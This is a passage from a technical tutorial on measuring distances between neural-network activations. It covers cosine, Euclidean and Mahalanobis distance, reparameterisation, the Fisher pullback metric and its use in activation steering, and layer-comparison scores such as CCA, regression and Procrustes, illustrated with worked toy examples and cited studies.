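Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, which describes how much each unit varies across inputs and how the units vary together. If the units are uncorrelated, the formula is the same as dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation and then taking the Euclidean distance.

Euclidean distance, which ignores shifts and rotations, counts a difference of 1 equally on every axis, even if one unit usually varies by 0.1 and another by 100. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) count as identical. It does depend on where the origin is, and it has no value for the cat in layer A, whose vector is (0, 0). Mahalanobis distance ignores every invertible affine change, provided that Σ comes from the changed activations. The stretch that turns layer A into layer C is one such change, and its effect on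 the bus shows how the formulas differ:

| Bus compared with | Truck, layer A | Dog, layer A | Truck, layer C | Dog, layer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By both Euclidean distance and cosine, the bus is closest to the truck in layer A and to the dog in layer C. Mahalanobis distance gives the same tie for closest in both layers.

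For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs in the same order, from closest to farthest. Many systems for comparing text scale their vectors to length 1, so they can use either measure for ranking.

### What people use them for

Search systems mostly use cosine. They turn each document and each query into a vector and return the documents whose vectors make the smallest angle with the query's. Mahalanobis distance is often used to detect unusual inputs, following a method that Kimin Lee and co-authors proposed in 2018. The method records the average activation vector for each of a classifier's classes, and flags a new input if its vector is far from even the nearest average, relative to how widely vectors usually spread around their class averages.

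A variant of Euclidean distance is a standard measure of how different two images look to people. In 2018, Richard Zhang and co-authors scaled the activation vector at each position in each image to length 1, then added up the weighted squared differences between the two images' vectors. The totals agreed with people's judgements better than older pixel-based measures did.

How well cosine works for text depends on the encoder, the model that turns sentences into vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Each measure's score was the rank correlation between its values and the datasets' labels. Ten of the encoders spread their variance fairly evenly over their dimensions, and on these the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 on average. In the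 other nine, a single coordinate held more than 1 percent of the total variance. On these, cosine scored just 0.324, and the best alternative beat it by 0.055.

Most encoders built for comparing text were in the evenly spread group, and most plain language models were in the other group. The datasets cover similarity, paraphrase and entailment but not retrieval, so they give only indirect evidence about it.

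### When a few dimensions take over

The trouble with those nine encoders has been familiar since about 2019, when Kawin Ethayarajh found that randomly chosen words in some language models had very high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a handful of dimensions by splitting the cosine into one contribution per dimension:

$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_i \frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

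In two layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one dimension out of 768 accounted for at least 99 percent of the average cosine between random tokens. The same effect would appear in the toy case if layer A had a third unit whose activation was 100 for every input. All six cosines would exceed 0.998, but the six Euclidean distances would not change.

A constant like this pushes cosines towards 1 but doesn't necessarily change which pairs are most similar. A dimension that varies widely between inputs is a bigger problem, because it can determine the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the dimension that contributed most to the cosine in XLNet's last layer. The recalculated cosines accounted for less than 3 percent of the variance in the original ones, so nearly all the variation depended on one dimension.

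They then set individual dimensions to zero inside four language models and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine had much less influence on the predictions.

Those models were small by today's standards, but newer ones show the same crowding. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 between random pairs of activation vectors in three code models, even in the layer of each model where the vectors were most evenly spread. To correct for this, the paper subtracts the average vector before computing cosines.

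The choice of vector within a model can matter just as much. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the mean cosine was 0.9999 between final states and 0.453 between averages of the model's token outputs.

Parupudi went beyond correlation by removing the dominant directions from the encoders. Removing the top ten raised cosine's average score on the nine crowded encoders from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87 percent of the alternatives' advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10 percent. This is good evidence that the dominant directions are responsible for that advantage, though removing them also removes any other information they carry.

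Language models also produce *massive activations*, which are easy to confuse with dominant dimensions. A massive activation is a single value that is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median value in the same vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 20 of 24 recent open models. The largest activations ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in the largest Gemma 3 model tested.

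*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from outliers that affect a whole dimension. Massive activations occur at very few tokens, often just the first one, so many comparisons never include them. But if two vectors have huge values in the same dimension, their cosine will be close to 1 regardless of their other values. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this to explain why outlier tokens from different images are so similar.

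### Same outputs, different distances

Subtracting an average or deleting a dimension assumes that the coordinates are basically right and need a repair. The reparameterisation argument questions whether there are right coordinates at all. When the next step multiplies the activation vector *h* by a matrix *W*, the inverse of any invertible matrix *D* in the weights cancels *D* in the activations:

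$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh$$

The stretch from layer A to layer C is one such *D*, and it changes both the cat's nearest neighbour and the bus's closest match by cosine. The claim that "the network treats the bus as more like a truck" is therefore based on one of many equivalent versions of the network.

*D* can change the distances almost without limit. The dot product of *x* and *y* becomes $x^\top D^\top D\,y$, so choosing *D* means choosing how to measure lengths and angles. If a set of activation vectors is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some *D* makes the cosine between every pair zero.

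Cain measured the size of this effect in two small trained image classifiers. In a network trained on Digits, a dataset of handwritten numerals, inserting a *D* and its compensating inverse changed the cosine between pairs of inputs by 0.133 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average change was 0.050. Neither network's predictions changed.

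Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, dividing the number of neighbours that appeared in both lists by the number of distinct neighbours across the two. The average score was about 0.72 in both networks. That corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so roughly 16 percent of neighbours changed, not 28 percent as Cain concludes. More uneven stretches had larger effects. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, about 37 percent of inputs in the CIFAR-10 network had a new nearest neighbour.

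The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, so the experiments are mainly useful for measuring the size of the effect. They come from a single-author preprint, and the network for photographs reached only 68 percent accuracy. Cain also imposed each *D* after training, so the results don't show that separate training runs would produce differences this large.

### When training leaves the scale open

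In some models, training does not uniquely determine the coordinates. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommender models, which learn a vector (an *embedding*) for every user and every item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying every user's first coordinate by 3 and dividing every item's first coordinate by 3 changes no prediction, but it changes the cosines between items.

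The penalty that keeps the learned numbers small determines whether this freedom to rescale remains after training. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, all the rescaled versions are equally good solutions, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. If it applies to each matrix separately, much as weight decay does in deep networks, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change cosines.

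When the penalty is on the product and there are as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and three reasonable rescalings gave very different similarities between items. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models. They also leave open whether the unique solution from the separate penalties gives the best similarities.

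*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the problem to the training objective rather than to cosine, and proposes forcing every item vector to have length 1 during training. An uneven rescaling would then usually break this constraint. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not work, because an arbitrary uneven rescaling has already changed their directions. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training with cosine directly, so the two papers disagree less than their titles imply.

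Bouhsine's proof does not cover the case where stretching one axis and shrinking another leaves the vectors' lengths unchanged. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 keeps both vectors at length 1 but raises their cosine to 0.5. When many items point in varied directions, no single rescaling can preserve all the lengths, so the proposal should still work in most realistic cases.

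It also fits Parupudi's finding that cosine does well on most encoders trained with a cosine objective. But one of these encoders, E5-Mistral, still had a crowded space and did better with other measures, so removing the freedom to rescale doesn't guarantee evenly spread vectors.

### Choosing coordinates on purpose

If no coordinates are right by default, a researcher can adopt a rule for choosing them. The best-known rule is *whitening*, which applies $D = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ to give the activations the same variance in every direction. Euclidean distance after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it. In the toy case, whitening turns the rectangles in layers A and C into the same square, so it no longer matters which of the two layers a researcher starts with.

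A simpler alternative is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines matched people's judgements of word similarity more closely after this step, and that later layers no longer seemed worse than early ones. Standardising undoes separate rescaling of each dimension, but not a change that mixes dimensions.

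Whitening gives every direction the same weight, including those with hardly any variation. The variances in Cain's Digits network ran from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening would stretch the weakest direction roughly 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weakest direction contains mostly noise, the distances will too. Whitening also needs many more inputs than units. If there are at least as many units as inputs, whitening the directions in which the inputs vary usually puts every pair of inputs at exactly the same distance.

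Strong directions can also carry useful information. When Parupudi removed the top ten directions in the ten evenly spread encoders, cosine's average score fell by 0.014.

For the last layer of a language model, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a different rule in 2023. Such a model has a vector for every word it can produce, and scores each word by the dot product of that vector with the activation vector. Park and co-authors wanted an inner product (a generalised dot product) that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as the gender of a noun and the language it belongs to. They called it the *causal inner product*. Under their assumptions, one that works for differences *u* and *v* between word vectors is

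$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top \Gamma^{-1} v$$

where Γ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Their condition allows other formulas too, so some choice remains.

For activation vectors, the matching formula uses Γ itself, so the squared distance is $(x-y)^\top \Gamma\,(x-y)$. This equals the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between the scores that *x* and *y* give each word. Two activation vectors are therefore close when they give nearly the same scores, apart from a constant added to every word's score, which does not affect the probabilities. Reparameterising the last layer changes the word vectors and the activation vectors together but leaves this distance unchanged.

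### Which changes a real network allows

The reparameterisation argument works for any invertible matrix *D* because it inserts *D* between two steps of the network. If the network has to keep its original architecture, the layer must produce *Dh* itself from different incoming weights, which its nonlinearity may make impossible.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces each negative number with zero. Tripling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant offset triples its output, so such a network could turn layer A into layer C. It could not produce layer B, because one of B's activations is −4. The tanh function keeps every activation between −1 and 1, which generally rules out the stretch too and leaves only reordering units or flipping their signs.

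This limits the argument, but the argument still counts against Euclidean distance and cosine in a ReLU layer. The changes permitted there include stretching some coordinates more than others, which alters both measures. Most rotations are excluded, but this doesn't help because rotations leave both measures unchanged.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are a more favourable case. Each layer adds to a shared vector called the *residual stream*. Before a layer uses this vector, a normalisation step such as RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector doesn't change this divisor, but stretching the vector more in some directions than others changes the divisor by a factor that varies with the input, which no fixed set of weights can correct.

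Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a transformer with a simplified RMSNorm and confirmed that they are harmless, since its prediction error barely changed. Rotations preserve both Euclidean distance and cosine, so the reparameterisation argument is weak against either measure in this residual stream. The argument is stronger for activations measured just after RMSNorm, which usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor after the division. The following weights can compensate for any change in those factors, so uneven stretches are possible again.

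Normalisation also gives a reason to prefer cosine to Euclidean distance in the residual stream. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out that a layer's computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length. Length still has some effect, because later additions change the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

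Rotations affect measures that depend on individual axes. The best alternative to cosine in Parupudi's tests compares the rank order of coordinates, so one giant coordinate counts only as the highest rank. Rotating a transformer with RMSNorm can preserve its outputs and cosines but spread the giant coordinate over hundreds of axes, which changes the ranks. The advantage of rank-based measures therefore depends on how training aligned the activations with the axes.

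Training favours particular axes. Elhage and colleagues found very large values concentrated on certain coordinates, although their transformers worked just as well when random rotations separated the coordinates of different layers. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards changes the model Adam produces, but not the one plain gradient descent produces.

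Adam may not be the only cause. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that normalisation layers also contribute. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided extreme outliers with a different optimiser, Muon, and other changes, but not with Muon alone.

The favoured axes differ between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m, a small language model, trained with different random seeds. In each version, they identified the three coordinates with the largest activations at the token where large activations concentrate. No coordinate appeared in more than one version's top three. In the version they followed through training, the top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

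In a ReLU network, weight decay also sets the scale of each unit. It penalizes large weights, and the penalty is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large. Distances in the trained network are therefore less arbitrary than the algebra alone suggests. However, other penalties would produce different scales, and the resulting distances are not guaranteed to match similarities in meaning.

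Even with fixed coordinates, a distance may not reflect what the rest of the network does with the activations. If the next step after layer A used only the first activation, the cat and the truck would produce identical results from there on, despite being 4 apart. Conversely, Mabrok (2026) notes in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* that activation vectors close in Euclidean distance may produce very different next-token predictions. Choosing coordinates based only on the layer's own activations cannot rule out either mismatch, because both depend on the weights of later layers.

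## Measuring a change in activation by its effect on the output

Later layers determine which differences between activation vectors affect the output, so one option is to measure the distance between two vectors by how much the network's outputs from them differ. Two nearby vectors are then far apart if they lead to very different outputs, and the distance between them is zero if they lead to the same output. This distance doesn't depend on a layer's axes, and reparameterising the network doesn't change it because the outputs stay the same.

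### Comparing two predictions

A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and an image classifier does the same for its classes. The usual measure of how far one such distribution *p* is from another, *q*, is *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

For each token *a*, the formula multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities by $p_a$. If *p* gives two tokens 0.5 each and *q* gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.005. The divergence is zero only when *p* and *q* are identical.

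KL divergence is not a metric, because it isn't symmetric. It is 1.27 from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.98, 0.02), but 0.60 in the other direction. The two directions nearly agree for small differences, which the construction below relies on.

### Building the metric

The last layer is the easiest place to start, because a language model computes its prediction directly from it. If $w_a$ is the word vector of token *a*, as in the causal inner product, and *z* is the last layer's activation vector, the token's score is $w_a \cdot z$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so the log-probability of a token is

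$$\log p_a = w_a \cdot z - A(z), \qquad A(z) = \log \sum_b e^{w_b \cdot z}$$

Suppose *z* changes by a small amount Δ. Putting the old and new log-probabilities into the formula for KL divergence gives an exact result:

$$\mathrm{KL} = A(z + \Delta) - A(z) - \bar w \cdot \Delta$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average token vector, weighted by the current probabilities. It is also the slope of *A* at *z*, so the last term cancels the part of *A*'s growth that is proportional to Δ. For small Δ, what remains comes from the curvature of *A*:

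$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta, \qquad H = \sum_a p_a (w_a - \bar w)(w_a - \bar w)^\top$$

The matrix *H* is the *Fisher information* of the prediction. Fisher information measures how sharply a distribution responds to a change in its parameters, by averaging the squared rates at which the log-probabilities change. Mabrok proves that the log-probability of token *a* changes at the rate $w_a - \bar w$.

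The quantity $\Delta^\top H \Delta$ is also the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its current probability. A change in the score of a very unlikely token therefore hardly counts. The formula based on Γ in the previous section is also a variance of this kind, but it weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

For an earlier layer, let *h* be the activation vector and δ a small change to it. The later layers turn *h* into *z*. Their Jacobian *J* is the table of rates at which each coordinate of *z* changes with each coordinate of *h*, so the change that reaches the last layer is approximately *J*δ. Substituting this for Δ gives

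$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J\delta)^\top H (J\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

*G* is called the *pullback metric* because it pulls the output's measure of distance back to an earlier layer. The length of a small change $\delta$ is $\sqrt{\delta^\top G \delta}$. Some changes can have length zero, so *G* is often only a pseudometric. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the approximation for the intermediate layers of a transformer.

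Several other ways of comparing distributions lead to the same *G* as KL divergence for small changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) justifies the choice of the Fisher metric with a theorem by the statistician Chentsov. Suppose we split one token into two and let a coin toss decide which of them appears. The toss carries no information about the activation vector, so the split should not change any distances. Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is, apart from its overall scale, the only local metric on probability distributions that is unaffected by all such splits.

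### A two-token example

Suppose a model has two units in its last layer and can only answer "yes" or "no". The vector for "yes" is (1, 0) and the vector for "no" is (0, 0), so the probability *p* of "yes" depends only on the first coordinate of the activation *z*. At *z* = (0, 0), both answers have probability 0.5. The Fisher information for the first coordinate is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 here, and the other entries of *H* are zero.

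A move of 0.2 along the first axis then gives a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005 (the exact value is 0.00499). A move of 10 along the second axis gives a divergence of exactly zero, although its Euclidean length is fifty times greater.

The effect of a move on the output depends on where the move starts. At *z* = (4, 0), the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.982, so *p*(1 − *p*) is only 0.018. Moving another 0.2 along the first axis gives a divergence of about 0.00035, one fourteenth of the earlier value.

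Now add an earlier layer with two units, *u* and *v*. The next step sets the first coordinate of *z* to 3*v* and the second to *u*. Back at the origin, the three matrices are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = J^\top H J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this layer, only movement along *v* affects the output. A move of 0.2 along *v* gives a divergence of about 0.045, nine times as much as in the last layer, because the network triples the change and the formula squares it.

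### Predicted and measured changes

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Picozzi tested the formula on 11 language models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. He made small changes to activation vectors at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. For each of 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, he predicted the KL divergence using ½δᵀ*G*δ and then measured the divergence the change caused. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

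Calculus guarantees this agreement for small enough changes, so the result is mostly a check that the calculation is right and that real models have a usable range of small steps.

Picozzi also ran a less predictable test with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. He removed one active feature at a time from a layer of Pythia-410m, 303 times, so the size of each change depended on the feature. The divergences predicted using *G* had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured ones. The feature's activation strength, which is closer to a Euclidean measure of the change, was also a fairly good guide, with a correlation of 0.896.

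### How uneven the metric is

Wang and colleagues calculated *G* exactly in four layers of GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. If the effect on the output depended only on Euclidean distance, *G* would be a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal weight. In every layer, the closest multiple differed from *G* by more than 97 percent of *G*'s size.

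That percentage is easy to misread, because it is high whenever *G* gives no weight to most directions. A *G* that weighted a tenth of the directions equally and the rest at zero would give 95 percent. The measured percentages correspond to equal weight on between 6 and 34 of the 768 directions. By another count, based on the entropy of *G*'s eigenvalues, the effective number of directions rose from about 18 in layer 3 to 131 in layer 11.

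The unevenness also depends on the coordinates, because stretching some directions more than others would change these figures. They describe how badly Euclidean distance predicts the effect of a change in activation when distance is measured in the coordinates GPT-2 Small learned, which researchers normally use.

### Choosing the least disruptive change

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector δ to its activations while it runs. Wang and colleagues used *G* to choose δ. Let *q* be the direction in which a concept's score rises fastest, and suppose we want the score to rise by ρ, so that *q* · δ = ρ. Of the vectors that satisfy this, the one with the smallest ½δᵀ*G*δ is proportional to $G^{-1}q$. Minimising Euclidean length instead would give a step along *q*.

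For example, suppose *G* gives the first of two directions a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01, and *q* is (1, 1). To raise the score by 1, the Euclidean choice is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted divergence of 0.126. The choice based on *G* is about (0.01, 0.99), which is a longer step by Euclidean distance but has a predicted divergence of 0.005, about 25 times smaller.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three changes of verb form, such as turning "run" into "runs". They steered with each method until the new form reached the same probability, then measured the KL divergence among unrelated tokens. In GPT-2 Small, five existing steering methods caused between 1.42 and 6.52 times as much unrelated change as theirs (medians). The existing methods choose *q* differently, so the fairer comparison is with Wang and colleagues' procedure using the identity matrix in place of *G*. That version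 caused 1.30 times as much unrelated change in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of two larger models, the ratio was 1.79 for Llama-3-8B and 2.45 for Qwen3-8B.

The figure for Qwen3-8B is the least reliable, because a comparison counted only if both versions reached the target probability, and the Euclidean version did so in only 23 to 36 percent of attempts on that model. The advantage was no longer statistically significant at about three quarters of the way through both larger models.

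Picozzi reports much larger gains. On average across his 11 models, Euclidean steps caused about 12 times as much output divergence as steps based on *G* when both were taken at a quarter of the depth, and 6.6 times as much at three quarters. The two sets of results are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues pushed some probabilities as high as 0.9 and fixed part of each step along *q* to ensure progress. Both papers support using *G* to choose small changes, but the gain from using it for larger ones may be modest.

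In practice, this use of *G* also brings back some dependence on coordinates. *G* is usually too close to singular to invert reliably, so both papers first add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which represents Euclidean distance in the layer's current coordinates. Picozzi found that adding a fresh identity matrix after a reparameterisation changed the chosen direction substantially, whereas transforming the added matrix along with *G* did not change it. The length $\sqrt{\delta^\top G \delta}$ avoids this problem because it needs no inverse.

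### Distances between whole predictions

*G* covers only small changes, and two different prompts usually lead to quite different predictions. For such pairs Picozzi skips *G* and compares the two output distributions directly, using the *Fisher–Rao distance*:

$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_a \sqrt{p_a q_a}$$

For very similar distributions, half the square of the Fisher–Rao distance is close to the KL divergence. Unlike KL divergence, the Fisher–Rao distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Its maximum is π, which it reaches when no token has nonzero probability under both distributions.

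Picozzi used distances between predictions in a version of RSA. He gave ten language models the same 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia and built a dissimilarity matrix for each model from the distances between its predictions. The models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models like Mamba. They used four different tokenizers, but RSA can still compare them. The mean rank correlation between the models' matrices was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for last layers when the matrices were built from cosine distances between activation vectors.

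Training pushes all the models to predict the same kind of text, and two perfect predictors would correlate at 1 however they worked internally. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the models have more in common internally than their activations suggest. Picozzi derives the agreement from how well the models predict. The same problem arose with Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks.

A model's prediction depends only on its last-layer vector, so the last-layer vectors contain all the information needed to produce the 0.88. The lower figure of 0.61 must come from using cosine distance, which also counts differences that don't affect the prediction.

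Some of the gap also depends on how one compares the models. On 160 sentence openings built from templates, the same method, which ranks distances, gave 0.935 for predictions and 0.755 for middle layers. Centred kernel alignment, which compares tables of dot products, gave 0.975 and 0.935. The choice of Fisher–Rao distance mattered less. In a separate check, agreement between predictions was 0.952 with Fisher–Rao distance and 0.892 with Euclidean distance between the lists of probabilities.

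### What the metric misses

The formula ½δᵀ*G*δ becomes less accurate as the change δ gets larger. In the two-token example, the formula gives a divergence of 2 for a move of 4 along the first axis from the origin, but the true divergence is 1.33. Picozzi found a similar decline in accuracy when he used *G* to predict how much steering would gain over the Euclidean version. The measured gain was 92 percent of the predicted gain for his smallest interventions and 76 percent for his largest.

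The formula's prediction of the best direction may stay accurate for larger steps than its prediction of the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues built artificial models small enough that they could find the least disruptive change exactly, then tested steps far larger than those for which they could guarantee the formula. The direction from *G* still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact answer. This is encouraging for steering, but it doesn't help measure the distance between two vectors.

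*G* also changes with the activation vector and with the rest of the prompt, so a layer has no single pullback metric. The same difference between two vectors may change the output a great deal after one sentence and hardly at all after another. One remedy is to average *G* over several prompts. Picozzi used four reference prompts and chose steering vectors that he could reuse on new prompts. For the same effect on the prompts he used to find them, these vectors disturbed the model's continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean ones did. But a direction can have little effect on average and still matter greatly in one rare context.

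A more basic limit is that *G* covers only the next token. In a transformer, attention makes activations from earlier in the text available at later positions, so a change at one position can affect a word many positions later. Suppose a story mentions that a character is left-handed, and this becomes relevant only two paragraphs later. Changing that information might leave the next token's probabilities unchanged, and *G* would then assign the change a length of zero. A metric could add up the divergence over many following tokens, but this would take more computation. Picozzi scores his reusable vectors on whole continuations but builds *G* from the next token alone.

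Computing *G* takes far more work than subtracting two vectors, even for one token. Calculating *J* in full for an 8-billion-parameter model would take thousands of Jacobian calculations at every step. Wang and colleagues instead kept the 1,000 most probable tokens and estimated the 50 directions that matter most, which still took the equivalent of about 280 partial runs of the model for each case. Methods that invert *G* are also sensitive to numerical precision. In two Pythia models, the directions Picozzi computed with 32-bit arithmetic had cosines of only 0.06 to 0.54 with those computed in a common 16-bit format.

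### Is this still a distance between representations?

A distance based on outputs can be small even when a layer represents two inputs very differently. A sentence about fashion and a sentence about the French Revolution might both make "Paris" almost certain as the next word, so the predictions would be nearly identical even if every layer represented the two topics differently. The distance can also be large for inputs with similar meanings, such as "She adopted a" and "She adopted an", because they require different next words.

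The distance between the predictions for two real inputs is also the same at every layer, because every layer leads to the same two outputs. It therefore can't show whether layer 3 arranges the inputs differently from layer 11. *G* does differ between layers, but it describes how the rest of the network would respond to a small change in activation, and the inputs being compared may be far apart.

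Picozzi's experiment with artificial languages supports the same conclusion. He trained three kinds of network on pairs of languages with known probabilities. Changing the language changed the distances between predictions almost exactly as those probabilities implied, while changing the kind of network made little difference. The distances therefore mostly reflected what the networks had learned to predict, and gave little information about how they computed their predictions.

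Euclidean distance and *G* are most useful together. If two nearby vectors are well separated in Euclidean distance but close under *G*, the layer distinguishes them in a way that hardly affects the next token. In the reverse case, a small error in compressing or reconstructing activations can have a large effect on the output. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that sparse autoencoders are usually trained to minimise Euclidean error, which need not preserve distances based on *G*. An autoencoder may therefore lose small differences that affect the output while keeping large ones that don't.

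## Scores that compare two layers over many inputs

The output-based distances above compare inputs two at a time. To compare two layers, a researcher has to turn many activation vectors into one score. The 2025 edition of Klabunde and colleagues' survey describes 36 ways to do this. Some are quite unusual, such as counting the holes in each layer's cloud of points.

Most measures work in one of two ways, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) point out in their paper on Bures and shape distances. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), linear regression and Procrustes distance fit a mapping from one layer's units to the other's. RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measure how similar the inputs are to one another within each layer, and then compare the two sets of similarities.

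In the formulas below, *X* and *Y* are the two activation matrices, with the same inputs as rows. Most methods start by *centring* each matrix, or subtracting each unit's average from its activations, so that the average input is at the origin. In layer A the averages are 1.5 and 2, so the cat moves from (0, 0) to (−1.5, −2). In layer C it moves to (−4.5, −2). After centring, the squared activations of A's two units add up to 9 and 16, and those of C's add up to 81 and 16. Most of the scores for A and C follow from these four sums.

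### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA looks for a weighted sum of *X*'s units and a weighted sum of *Y*'s units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for another pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has one correlation for each unit of the narrower layer. If that layer has *p* units, a common summary is the mean squared correlation:

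$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2$$

Layers A and C need no search. Their first units differ only by a factor of three, which doesn't affect correlation, and their second units are identical. Both correlations are therefore 1, and so is the score. A and B also score 1 once we drop B's silent unit, whose correlation is undefined because its activation never varies.

Applying an invertible affine transformation to either layer doesn't change the CCA score. CCA also gives every direction the same weight, even one that contains almost none of the layer's variation and may be mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that small perturbations can change CCA's results considerably when a layer varies far more in some directions than in others. SVCCA, from Raghu and colleagues, reduces this problem by discarding the directions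 with the least variance before running CCA, usually keeping enough to account for 99 percent of the variance.

### Linear regression

The regression score is the share of *X*'s variance that the best weighted sums of *Y*'s units explain, with the weights in a matrix *W*:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \|X - YW\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The *Frobenius norm* $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $X$. The regression score is 1 between A and B and between A and C, in both directions.

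The score can depend on which layer is the target. In the earlier example, a single unit that copied A's first unit explained 9/25 (36 percent) of A's variance, but it explains 81/97 (84 percent) of C's. Stretching the target changes the score because it changes how much each of the target's units counts, whereas the weights can undo any stretching of the predicting layer. Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the target doesn't affect the score.

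Alex Williams, a neuroscientist who has worked on many of these measures, explains the asymmetry in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. A high regression score means that one system has the information needed to reconstruct the other, but the two may organise that information differently.

### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. It turns one centred layer until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measures the mismatch that is left:

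$$d(X,Y) = \min_Q \|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

Here *Q* ranges over the orthogonal matrices, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions). If the widths differ, the narrower layer is first padded with columns of zeros. The singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives the best *Q* directly as $UV^\top$.

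For A and C, $X^\top Y$ has 27 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the nuclear norm is 43. The squared distance is 25 + 97 − 86 = 36, and the distance is 6. No rotation reduces this distance, because the two rectangles are already aligned. For A and B, the squared distance is 25 + 25 − 50 = 0.

The distance of 6 would double if we doubled both layers. To avoid this, researchers often scale each centred matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1 and report an angle:

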